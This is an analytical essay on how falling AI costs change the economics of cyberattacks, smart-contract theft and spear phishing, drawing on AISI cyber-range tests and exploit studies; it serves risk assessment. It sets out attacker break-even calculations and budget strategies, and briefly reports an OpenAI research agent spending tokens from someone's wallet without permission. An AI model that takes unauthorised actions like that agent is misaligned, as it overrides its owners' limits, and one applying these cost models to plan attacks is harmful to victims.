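Few people who want to misuse AI need to train a model. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability, and by six to seven months on computer security. The largest open-weight models need servers full of expensive chips, which a user would normally rent, but smaller ones fit on a single consumer graphics card. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one such card matched frontier models from a year earlier or less.

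For somebody who already owns the card, c is little more than the cost of electricity, and nobody can close their account or see their prompts. But one card produces tokens slowly. At 50 tokens a second, it would take about ten days to write the 43 million tokens that o4-mini used on FrontierMath. A year is a reasonable first guess at how long an ordinary person must wait after a frontier model reaches a given score before they can privately run a model that matches it, but people who can rent many machines still have an advantage on tasks that need many tokens.

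### Reasons to distrust the trend

Benchmark scores can rise without any gain in ability, because the internet text that developers train models on may contain the test questions or close copies of them. A cheap model released a year after a benchmark has had more chance to train on the answers than the expensive model it is supposed to match, which would make prices seem to fall faster than they did. When Zhu dropped the benchmarks that researchers had flagged as contaminated, the ranking of models barely changed, but the rate of price change moved by 0.49 log points a year. The full quality-adjusted fall was only 0.73 log points, so a ranking can be reliable while the price trend based on the same scores is not.

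Small models may also be less capable than their benchmark scores suggest. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and that below some size a model may be unable to act as a capable general agent however well it is trained. Most of the evidence for fast price falls comes from questions with short, checkable answers. Fixing software bugs takes many steps and is closer to the work of a computer attack, and for that task Gundlach and colleagues could not rule out that prices had stayed flat. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article made a similar point about ordinary business use, where the bill includes retries, checking and a person to approve the result. An attacker may not need the approval but still has to pay for failed attempts.

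The economist Nils Lehr asked in another comment how much of the decline investors were paying for, since AI companies have sold their services at a loss. The price of open-weight models suggests that subsidies are not the main cause. Many firms host the same models and have little reason to lose money on them, yet on the science questions the price of reaching a given score with those models fell almost as fast as the market average. But the hosts may also have cheap finance. Fortune reports that Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion in data-centre bonds vulnerable if token prices don't keep up. The companies that built these data centres borrowed before they had signed tenants.

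A low price helps an attacker just as much when it is subsidised, for as long as the subsidy lasts. If the subsidies ended, rented access could become more expensive for a time, but a model that someone had already downloaded would cost the same to run.

### Why this is not a learning curve

All of these studies fit price against time. Fitting Wright's law would require a count of the tokens produced so far, which none of the price series includes. The product also changes more than it does in solar manufacturing, where a factory makes roughly the same panel more cheaply each year. The cheapest model that scores 75% on a science exam may be a different one, from a different company, every few months.

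A rough calculation suggests that production alone is unlikely to explain the fall. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, which is about 2.2 doublings. If the total number of tokens ever produced grew at the same rate, a 13-fold fall in price would mean a learning rate of about 69% per doubling, and a fivefold fall about 52%. The rate for solar panels is about 20%. Much of the fall must come from research, distillation from stronger models and competition, none of which depends simply on how many tokens people buy.

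If research and competition continue at their current pace, extrapolating the five- to 13-fold annual fall in price is a fair way to forecast the price of a benchmark score a year or so ahead, with some allowance for the fall slowing as a capability ages. The trend does not show what would happen to the price if a government restricted sales of AI, or if developers stopped building the larger models that the small ones learn from.

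## Simulated network attacks: what more spending buys

Most AI price data comes from exam questions, which a model can answer in a few minutes. Taking over a company's computer network requires many steps in sequence, and a model that has to stop early might have succeeded if it had continued. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which commissioned RAND's cyberattack trial, has measured how the results of simulated attacks change when models can spend more.

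One of AISI's two kinds of test is a set of 96 narrow cyber tasks, self-contained puzzles in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a practice system to prove it got in. The tasks have four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest usually call for ten years in the field. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, each task has an estimate of how long a human expert would need. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. The longest estimate is 12 hours.

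The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model attempts a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates the network of a small company with about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take full control, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. It finished three of ten runs and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three.

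Every run has a token budget, the number of tokens the model may use before the tester stops it. AISI usually allows 2.5 million tokens for a narrow task and 100 million for the network.

### Each doubling buys about the same gain

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests of models on narrow tasks with budgets raised to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens helped about as much as going from five to ten million, but cost five times as much. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after the budget passed ten million tokens.

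Extra tokens did much less for models released before around November 2025, which tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes. The gains also depend on the kind of task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten models were still improving on the cyber tasks at 50 million tokens, while on a set of medical questions every model levelled off within 16,000. A model attacking a practice system can try something and see whether it worked, but it usually gets no such feedback when answering a medical question.

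Bigger budgets do not always give better value. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models on security tasks, calculated the cost per success on difficult challenges at a range of budgets. The cost was high at small budgets because hardly any runs succeeded. It fell as budgets grew, then rose again as more of the money went to runs that had already gone wrong. An attacker who knew which budget gave the lowest cost per success would stop each attempt at that point and start another.

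### Longer jobs need bigger budgets

Starting again does not help if every attempt is too short. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens, so on that evidence 100 attempts of one million tokens each would all have failed. Similarly, in a test of command-line work, McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among ten separate attempts beat spending it on one long attempt only once the budget reached five to ten million tokens.

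The minimum budget rises with the length of the job. AISI took 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve each one. The relationship was a power law:

tokens needed = k × (human time)^α

Here k is a constant and α is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If α is 1, a job that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and if α is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. AISI's rule of thumb is that a minute of human work takes thousands of tokens, an hour takes millions and a week takes billions. These figures rise faster than the formula does, so they are useful only as rough orders of magnitude. The Last Ones fits the middle of the range, at 30 million tokens for 20 hours, or 1.5 million an hour.

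A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, which makes models look unable to do them. AISI measures this with a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models, the estimated horizon is about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is less certain because it is longer than any task in the set, and only six of the tasks take eight hours or more.

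The horizon grew sevenfold when the budget grew 20-fold. The power law alone would predict at least 20-fold growth, but it describes the cheapest successful run, while the horizon requires success four times out of five. Models also fail on long tasks for reasons that more tokens don't fix. If this trend continues, a tenfold larger budget would let a model handle tasks about 4.5 times as long.

The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens. A government that tracks progress with small budgets would underestimate how fast AI is improving for well-funded attackers.

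### The same curve at a lower price

A claim that a model can do something is therefore incomplete unless it includes the budget used. McFadyen and colleagues argue for testing with large budgets, to show what well-funded actors could achieve, and with small ones, to show what people with less money could do.

When tokens get cheaper, the same budget buys more of them. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Between those points the budget doubles about 4.6 times, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. A tenfold fall in price is 3.3 doublings, which adds about 18 points for anyone whose token budget stays in that range. The table uses a starting price of $0.85 per million tokens, roughly what AISI's runs with Claude Opus 4.6 cost.

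| Attacker's budget per attempt | At the old price | After a tenfold price cut |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | 2 million tokens, 5% success | 20 million tokens, 23% success |
| $42.50 | 50 million tokens, 30% success | 500 million tokens, 48% success |

The poorer attacker's chance of success rises 4.6-fold and the richer one's 1.6-fold, even though the model is the same. The bottom right figure is the least certain because it depends on the logarithmic pattern continuing well past the budgets AISI tested.

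In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

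*GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If every token were billed at the input rate, the run would have cost $585. But an AI agent resends its record of the job so far at each step, and OpenAI charges only $0.40 per million for input tokens the model has recently processed. The token mix below is a guess that gives a total close to the real bill.

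| Kind of token | Share of the run | Millions of tokens | List price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 9% | 6.6 | $8.00 | $52.60 |
| Repeated input | 88% | 64.3 | $0.40 | $25.70 |
| Output | 3% | 2.2 | $40.00 | $87.70 |
| Total | 100% | 73.1 | | $166.00 |

A gang with $20,000 could pay for 119 runs like this. If prices fell five- to 13-fold in a year, the rate researchers have measured on exam questions, the same money would then buy about 600 to 1,550 runs. There is much less evidence that prices fall this fast for long tasks.

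For a single target, $168 is already too little to keep many people out. Safeguards are probably the bigger obstacle. AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards, but people who rent them from OpenAI get them with safeguards on. Price matters more to an attacker who wants to try hundreds of networks or whose task needs billions of tokens.

### Cheaper tokens or fewer tokens

A better model often does the same job with fewer tokens, which lowers the bill just as a price cut would. This is an objection to the argument so far, which treats price cuts as separate from model improvements. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* assumed identical token prices for that model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and still found that successful runs were substantially cheaper with Astra. OpenAI lists token efficiency among its reasons for considering Astra a significant advance in cyber capability.

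A higher price per token doesn't always mean a higher bill, as the GPT-5.2 run on FrontierMath showed. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, but coding tasks cost about the same because the new model used about a third as many tokens. On a broader set of tests, GPT-6 Astra saved fewer tokens and cost more than GPT-5.6 Sol.

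In the Zero Energy results, the median cost fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, a factor of about 2.6. At the older model's list prices ($10 for new input, $1 for repeated input and $50 for output), the run in the table would have cost about $240 instead of $166. Lower prices therefore explain roughly a factor of 1.4, and the remaining factor of 1.8 comes from the newer model needing fewer tokens. This split assumes that both models used a similar mix of tokens and that AISI paid list prices.

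Attackers have no reason to care whether lower prices or fewer tokens did more to reduce the cost of an attack, but the difference matters to anyone trying to keep a threat model up to date. A price cut is public the day it happens and applies to everything the model could already do, while people discover a saving in tokens only when they run the test again.

Cheaper tokens cannot produce every improvement, at least at the budgets tested. GPT-5.6 Sol's tokens cost half as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's, but it never solved Zero Energy. McFadyen and colleagues split the progress of successive models into reach (the share of tasks a model solves in at least two of its five runs), reliability (how often it solves the tasks within its reach) and efficiency (how many tokens it needs for them). Most of the progress came from reach and reliability. Efficiency improved unevenly, although the cyber tasks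 were among those where it improved most.

Even whether a model can complete a task depends on the budget. A task that seems out of reach at 100 million tokens may need 300 million, and a tester who could not afford the larger budget would mistake a price barrier for a missing ability. Testing a model over a wide range of budgets can distinguish the two for a given task.

### Open models, four to seven months behind

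An attacker who wants to avoid safeguards can use an open-weight model instead. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed American models. On 70 of the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI put the open-weight models' overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

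The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

| Model | Weights | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Progress on the 32-step network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | $85 | 16 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | $85 | About as far as GLM-5.2 |
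| GLM-5.2 | Open | $46 | 11 steps on average |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open | $1.19 | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The $1.19 run was 71 times cheaper than the $85 run, but it made less progress. V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for cyber tasks even when it came out. Both runs used 100 million tokens, and tokens used after a model gets stuck add to the bill without producing progress. GLM-5.2's cost advantage also shrinks when measured per completed step. Its runs cost about $4.20 per step, against $5.30 for Opus 4.6, though later steps may be harder than early ones.

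On shorter tasks, the open models did cost less. AISI compared costs on the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task against $0.28 for V4-Pro, and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 against $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The comparison favours the weaker model in each pair because it includes only tasks that model solves reliably. AISI also ran the open models through other hosting companies, whose charges may differ from the advertised prices.

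A stronger open model followed almost at once, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on The Last Ones. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished the network in one of ten runs and reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. By then four publicly released closed models had finished the network, the best in seven of ten runs. On a separate test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 achieved the most serious outcome in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models averaged 20.

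Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed, about four months after Mythos Preview first finished the network. The two models are not equally useful to an attacker, however. If failed and successful runs cost the same, a model that succeeds once in ten runs must cost a sixth as much per run to match the cost per success of one that succeeds six times. With only ten runs, one success is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 44%.

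### People with an AI assistant

These tests measure what a model does alone, while RAND's trial tested people with and without AI. Half of its 157 participants had access to leading AI models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half had no AI. Participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, some of them in cybersecurity. They had eight hours to work on chains of challenges, with each chain representing a complete attack.

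Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, access to AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by five. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. RAND reports that most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed.

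A trial of this size would miss quite large effects. If participants had split evenly between two skill levels, each comparison would have had about 39 people per side and a margin of error of around 22 points. An 18-point gain for novices would matter a great deal if it were real, but the trial is too small to confirm it or rule it out.

Novices gained most from the AI on the first questions in a chain, where it gave them basic knowledge and perhaps the confidence to keep going. Safeguards also hindered participants with AI. Half of them met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

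Newer software had already surpassed these results when RAND published them in May 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) retried the same challenges with Claude Code, a program that lets a model carry out work on a computer instead of only giving advice in a chat window. Using Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

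In the decision rule, this is mostly a fall in k, the cost of everything except the tool. The participants in the trial already had free access to strong AI models and eight hours to use them, so a lower token price would not have helped them. They lacked the skill to act on the models' advice, and the agent supplied that skill. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve challenges of this kind. They did not test this with novices, but based the claim on how little they had to do themselves.

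### Networks with nobody watching

The largest difference between these tests and a real attack is that nobody defends the network. The Last Ones has no security staff or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI says it cannot tell from its results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Zero Energy only partly closes the gap between simulated and real networks. It runs automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI responds to an attack. According to Zorz, AISI listed other ways the range was easier than a real network. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The simulated company also has no real users and keeps everything on its own premises, while most organisations rely on cloud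 services.

Active defenders would probably lower the spending curve and change its shape. In a test with no alarms, more tokens give the attacker more chances to find a way through. In a monitored network, they also create more activity for defenders to notice, and an attacker who is thrown out has to start a new and possibly harder attempt. Spending more could therefore stop helping well before 50 million tokens. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include defenders, but such tests would cost much more to run, and their results would depend on how good the defenders were. Tests of attack alone also don't measure how AI helps defenders.

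The tests also leave out costs at the start and end of an attack. The models begin with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain, and stop once they control it, before the attack has earned any money. The price of a run is therefore closer to the cost of one stage than to the cost of the whole attack.

The token price doesn't reflect how long an attack takes. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, which would give a security team almost two days to spot it. GPT-6.2 Astra cut that to 15.4 hours, short enough to start after staff leave on Friday evening and finish on Saturday morning.

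## Theft from blockchain contracts: the point at which an attack pays

AISI's simulated attacks show what an attempt costs but not what it would earn. Researchers can measure both for smart contracts, which are programs that hold digital money and pay it out by fixed rules, without anyone approving the payments. These programs run on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers. Because a contract's code and balance are both public, researchers can copy the ledger, attack the copy and calculate in dollars how much a thief would have taken.

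*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that losses from smart contract theft are often instant and irreversible. The thief needs no money mules because no bank is involved. Schneier (2025), in *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, calls smart contracts "a dumb idea" because they lack a human process, which he considers a security feature.

### One scan and its accounts

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. In simulation, they tested 10 AI models on 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Each model had eight attempts per contract, of up to an hour each. Together, the models successfully attacked 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

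Some models may have read about the older thefts in their training data. On the 34 contracts robbed after most of the models' training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 succeeded on 19 and took up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the value.

These figures are revenue, not profit, because every contract on the list was known to be flawed. A thief would also have to pay to search contracts that turn out to be sound. To estimate that cost, Xiao and colleagues started with the 9.4 million contracts that appeared on the blockchain Binance Smart Chain in the six months to October 2025. They kept those that issued a standard type of token, had traded in September, had published their source code and had at least $1,000 of liquidity, which is roughly the money available to people selling the token.

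That left 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. GPT-5 examined each one once and found two flaws that a thief could have exploited for profit. The right-hand column below shows the same two flaws found at a 70.2% lower cost, based on the study's data on token use.

| | Scan in October 2025 | Same finds, 70.2% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the whole scan | $3,476 | $1,036 |
| Simulated revenue | $3,694 | $3,694 |
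| Total profit | $218 | about $2,660 |
| Cost per contract scanned | $1.22 | $0.36 |
| Revenue per contract scanned | $1.30 | $1.30 |
| Profit per exploit | $109 | about $1,330 |
| Average theft needed to break even | $1,738 | $518 |

The original profit was about 6% of the money spent. Xiao and colleagues based their profit calculation on GPT-5 because it was cheaper to run than Sonnet 4.5, and finding the same flaws with a model that cost 7% more would have lost money. Profit also depends on luck, because if scans like this one find two flaws on average, about four in ten will find one or none, and most of those will lose money.

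The cost estimate includes only the fee for using the model, not the time spent setting up the scan, the work of hiding the proceeds or the risk of arrest. But the revenue estimate covers only what the contracts would have yielded on one day in October, and an earlier attack could have made more. The larger flaw was worth about $2,500 that day but could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was in the market.

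Even a reliable 6% profit would tempt almost no one, because the pool of contracts is small. It covered six months of new tokens on one blockchain, so repeating the scan on new arrivals would bring in roughly $7,400 a year before costs. A thief who wants more has to scan more contracts, most obviously the roughly 20,650 that the researchers excluded for having less than $1,000 of liquidity.

Scanning those at $1.22 each would cost about $25,200. If flaws were as common there, the scan would find 14 or 15, and each would have to yield $1,738 on average to break even, which is more than most of these contracts could pay out. At 36 cents each, the scan would cost $7,500 and the break-even theft would fall to $518, so the most valuable contracts in the group could be worth scanning. Another price cut of the same proportion would lower the break-even theft to about $154.

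### Cheaper tokens, shorter runs and better models

Xiao and colleagues expected costs to keep falling. They found that the median number of tokens used in a successful theft fell by 70.2% over four generations of Claude models, although one of their chart captions gives the overall fall as 65.8%. With a 65.8% fall, the cheaper scan would make about $2,500 instead of $2,660.

A bigger problem is that the token trend covers only successful scans. GPT-5 found nothing in 2,847 of the 2,849 contracts, and scanning those accounted for nearly all of the cost. A newer model may find a flaw sooner but take just as long to read a contract that has none. The $2,660 figure is right only if the unsuccessful scans get shorter too.

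Cheaper tokens lower the cost of every scan, including those that find nothing. If token prices fell fivefold, the low end of the yearly declines that researchers have measured on exam questions, the same scan would cost $695 and make a profit of about $3,000.

Better models mostly increase the revenue from an attack. In one year, the share of recent contracts that models could rob rose from 2% to 56%. Models also got better at taking all the money a flaw exposed. From one contract in the benchmark, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. In the October scan, free tokens would raise the profit to $3,694 at most, while a better model that found four flaws of the same average size at the old price would make $3,912.

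The study's figure for simulated revenue, which doubled about every 1.3 months, therefore reflects skill far more than price. The same is true of the follow-up, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which used 12 contracts from thefts reported in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues calculate that revenue has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. They gave no costs for this test, so it can't show who could afford the attacks.

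*CyberChainBench* (2026), a benchmark of real blockchain flaws, reports costs, and the more expensive models did not reliably score higher. DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% on carrying out thefts, at $0.37 a case. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.2% at $14.92. If the score is treated as a success rate, each success cost about $1 with DeepSeek V4, $10.50 with Opus 4.7 and $74 with Gemini. DeepSeek V4 fell well behind the best model on cases of medium difficulty but not on easy ones, so the cheapest model may already be good enough for simple flaws in small contracts.

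### Why thieves used to leave small targets alone

Herley, who argued that online attacks are never free, also explains that most people escape harm, even when they neglect basic precautions, because attacking them would not pay. The number of people a criminal attacks depends on how quickly costs rise with the number of targets. Spam costs little more to send to two million people than to one million, so spammers send it to everybody. Herley told a 2010 workshop that when costs grow that slowly, "you attack everyone as often as possible" (Threatpost, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*).

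Most other attacks take some effort for each victim. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally let a criminal into their bank account, but *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the names are worth. Criminals who make this effort have to target people who have much more than average to steal. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that these criminals need wealth to be both visible and concentrated, and that they ignore the vast majority of users.

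Picking the right victims is hard when few are worth attacking. Suppose one person in 10,000 is, and a criminal needs one success in 20 attempts to cover costs. The criminal needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among the worthwhile victims as among everyone else, and few signs are that good. Without one, a criminal who attacks anyway loses money, and most of the worthwhile victims go unharmed too.

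The cost of scanning contracts rises in proportion to the number scanned, unlike the cost of spam, but each scan is so cheap that a thief can profit even if nearly all of them find nothing. With an average theft of $1,847, a $1.22 scan breaks even if one contract in 1,514 has a usable flaw. In the October pool, about one in 1,425 did. At 36 cents a scan, roughly one in 5,080 would be enough. If a skilled person had to spend a day on each contract, at an assumed cost of $800, more than two in five contracts would need a usable flaw to break even.

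The blockchain also shows how much money potential victims have, which the criminals Herley describes usually have to guess. Scanning all 9.4 million new contracts would have cost about $11.5 million, but using public trading and liquidity records to narrow the scan cut the cost to $3,476.

Small and obscure targets lose their protection when attempts get cheaper. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* describes an "accidental shelter" that advanced cryptographic systems once had, because few attackers understood the code and it often guarded less money than simpler contracts. In 2026 the firm saw the first two known attacks on one type of live system. Friendly hackers used one to rescue about $1.5 million. In the other, a thief took 5 ETH (Ethereum's currency), worth about $15,500 at January's price.

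### Thefts in 2026

People who investigate these thefts believe the change has begun. DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars* reports that hackers used to spend time only on high-value targets but now search for anything, even a few hundred dollars. Stephen Ajayi of Hacken, a blockchain security firm, told the site that attackers were making identical attempts on many contracts at once and probing thousands within minutes. That points to automation, though an ordinary script could do the same without AI.

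The age of the contracts is another sign. CertiK, a security firm, counted 73 thefts in the first half of 2026 that used flaws in code at least a year old, compared with 45 in all of 2025, according to an article on the website of LCX, a crypto exchange. These were about a third of the 204 code-flaw thefts that CertiK (2026) recorded in those six months. But the number of old contracts grows every year, which would raise the count somewhat even without AI. CertiK's Natalie Newson says it can be difficult to prove AI's role in a particular theft.

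The theft of $26 million from Truebit in January 2026 (The Record, *At least $26 million in crypto stolen from Truebit platform*, 2026) shows how difficult it is to tell whether a thief used AI. Several researchers suspected AI because the contract was more than five years old. Cheng and colleagues later included the contract in their test, and only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview could steal from it. Anthropic released both models after the theft, so a Claude model that was public at the time probably did not carry it out alone. A person could have done so with or without AI.

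The evidence that attackers used AI is no firmer for a $4.7 million theft from Secret Network, a blockchain project. *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, says they used AI tools, but software generated the entry from a news article.

*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the best-documented case of an AI agent taking cryptocurrency. In June 2026 an OpenAI research model was updating a crypto trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on a test network. When it failed to get free ones, it spent tokens from somebody's wallet without permission. The tokens had little real value, and the case involved no human thief or flawed contract.

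Cheaper AI scanning for flaws may be increasing the number of thefts without adding much to total losses. Immunefi, which runs bounty programmes for finding flaws, counted 207 crypto hacks in the first half of 2026, the most in any six months, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026). But Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) found that most of the roughly $764 million stolen in the second quarter was taken through compromised people, keys and infrastructure. Two attacks linked to North Korea accounted for three-quarters of the total. A fall in the price of using AI models hardly changes what thieves of that kind can afford.

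### Who pays for the defender's scan

An auditor can run the same scan for the same $1.22. Whether defenders benefit as much as thieves depends on what they earn from a find. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, compare a thief with a bounty hunter, who reports flaws in return for a share of the money at risk. Both pay c for a scan, and each has an even chance of finding a flaw first. If a fraction ρ of contracts is flawed and the bounty is a share b of the contract's value V, they break even at:

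thief: V = 2c ÷ ρ

bounty hunter: V = 2c ÷ (b × ρ)

If a scan costs $3, one contract in 1,000 is flawed and bounties are 10% of what could be stolen, a thief breaks even on contracts worth $6,000 and a bounty hunter on contracts worth $60,000. Cutting the cost of scanning by 70% lowers these thresholds to $1,800 and $18,000 but leaves a tenfold range of contract values in which only the thief has a reason to search. Reinvesting the winnings widens the thief's advantage, since at $3 a scan, a $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 more scans and a $10,000 bounty for about 3,300. The Block's *"It's an unfair game"* (2026) reports a similar warning from Ronghui Gu, who runs CertiK, that attackers using AI outspend defenders.

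The disadvantage applies to outsiders who search other people's contracts for a fee of a tenth of the value at stake. An owner protects the whole value and has to scan only one contract. If a thief would otherwise be certain to find any flaw, a $3 scan is worth buying for a contract that holds more than $3,000. Repeating a $1.22 scan every week would cost about $63 a year.

How soon a scan starts also matters. Gervais and Zhou could date the flaw in 19 past thefts, and half of those they measured had been open for more than 24 days before the theft. They estimate that OpenAI's o3-pro would beat the thief 46.5% of the time if the scan started as soon as the flaw appeared, and 21% if it started a week later. A single audit before launch catches only the flaws that models can find at that time, so security firms now recommend continuous scanning.

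Flaws can be hard to fix even after someone finds them, because developers generally can't edit a contract once it is on the blockchain unless they built in a way to replace or pause it. Many old contracts no longer have a maintainer, and their developers are often anonymous.

Xiao and colleagues could not reach the developers of either flawed contract they found. They wrote to the developers of the first, using contact details left in the source code, but got no answer. While they were arranging a rescue with SEAL, a security group, an anonymous hacker recovered the money and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the second contract. Four days after the AI discovered its flaw, an attacker used it to take about $1,000.

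## Scams and fake sexual images: old harms made cheap

Writing a convincing lie takes much less skill than robbing a smart contract, which few thieves have ever understood well enough to do. Con artists have always been able to research a victim and write a tailored letter, and a good photo editor could put one person's face on another's body long before AI. For these harms, AI mostly does what a skilled person could already do, often less well, so nearly all that changes is the price.

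### The choice between cheap and convincing

Phishing messages try to trick people into clicking a link, giving up a password or sending money. Criminals used to choose between bulk email, which is nearly free but generic, and spear phishing, which is written for one person and works much better but takes time. Spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches, according to figures from the security company Barracuda cited in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026).

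*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could tailor phishing emails to each target. Its 101 participants, recruited mainly through universities, thought they had signed up for marketing emails and were randomly split into four groups. Of those sent an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails from an AI tool that looked each person up online before writing to them, and 56% for emails from the same tool with human corrections. With about 25 people in each group, the last three results are indistinguishable.

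The costs differed. Researching one person and writing to them by hand took about 34 minutes, while the tool did both for about four cents. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates.

Heiding and colleagues then estimated what a scammer would earn:

expected revenue per email = chance of a click × chance that a click leads to a payment × size of the payment

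They put the payment at $136. They lacked data on crime, so they took the second probability from online advertising, where about 2.35% of clicks lead to a sale. An expert's email is then worth 0.54 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.73. An expert who spends half an hour on each email brings in $3.46 an hour, less than the average Russian wage of $5.47, which the study used as an estimate of what a scammer in a poorer country could earn from honest work. Each AI email is worth almost the same, but a scammer who spends a minute supervising each one could send 60 an hour and bring in about $100.

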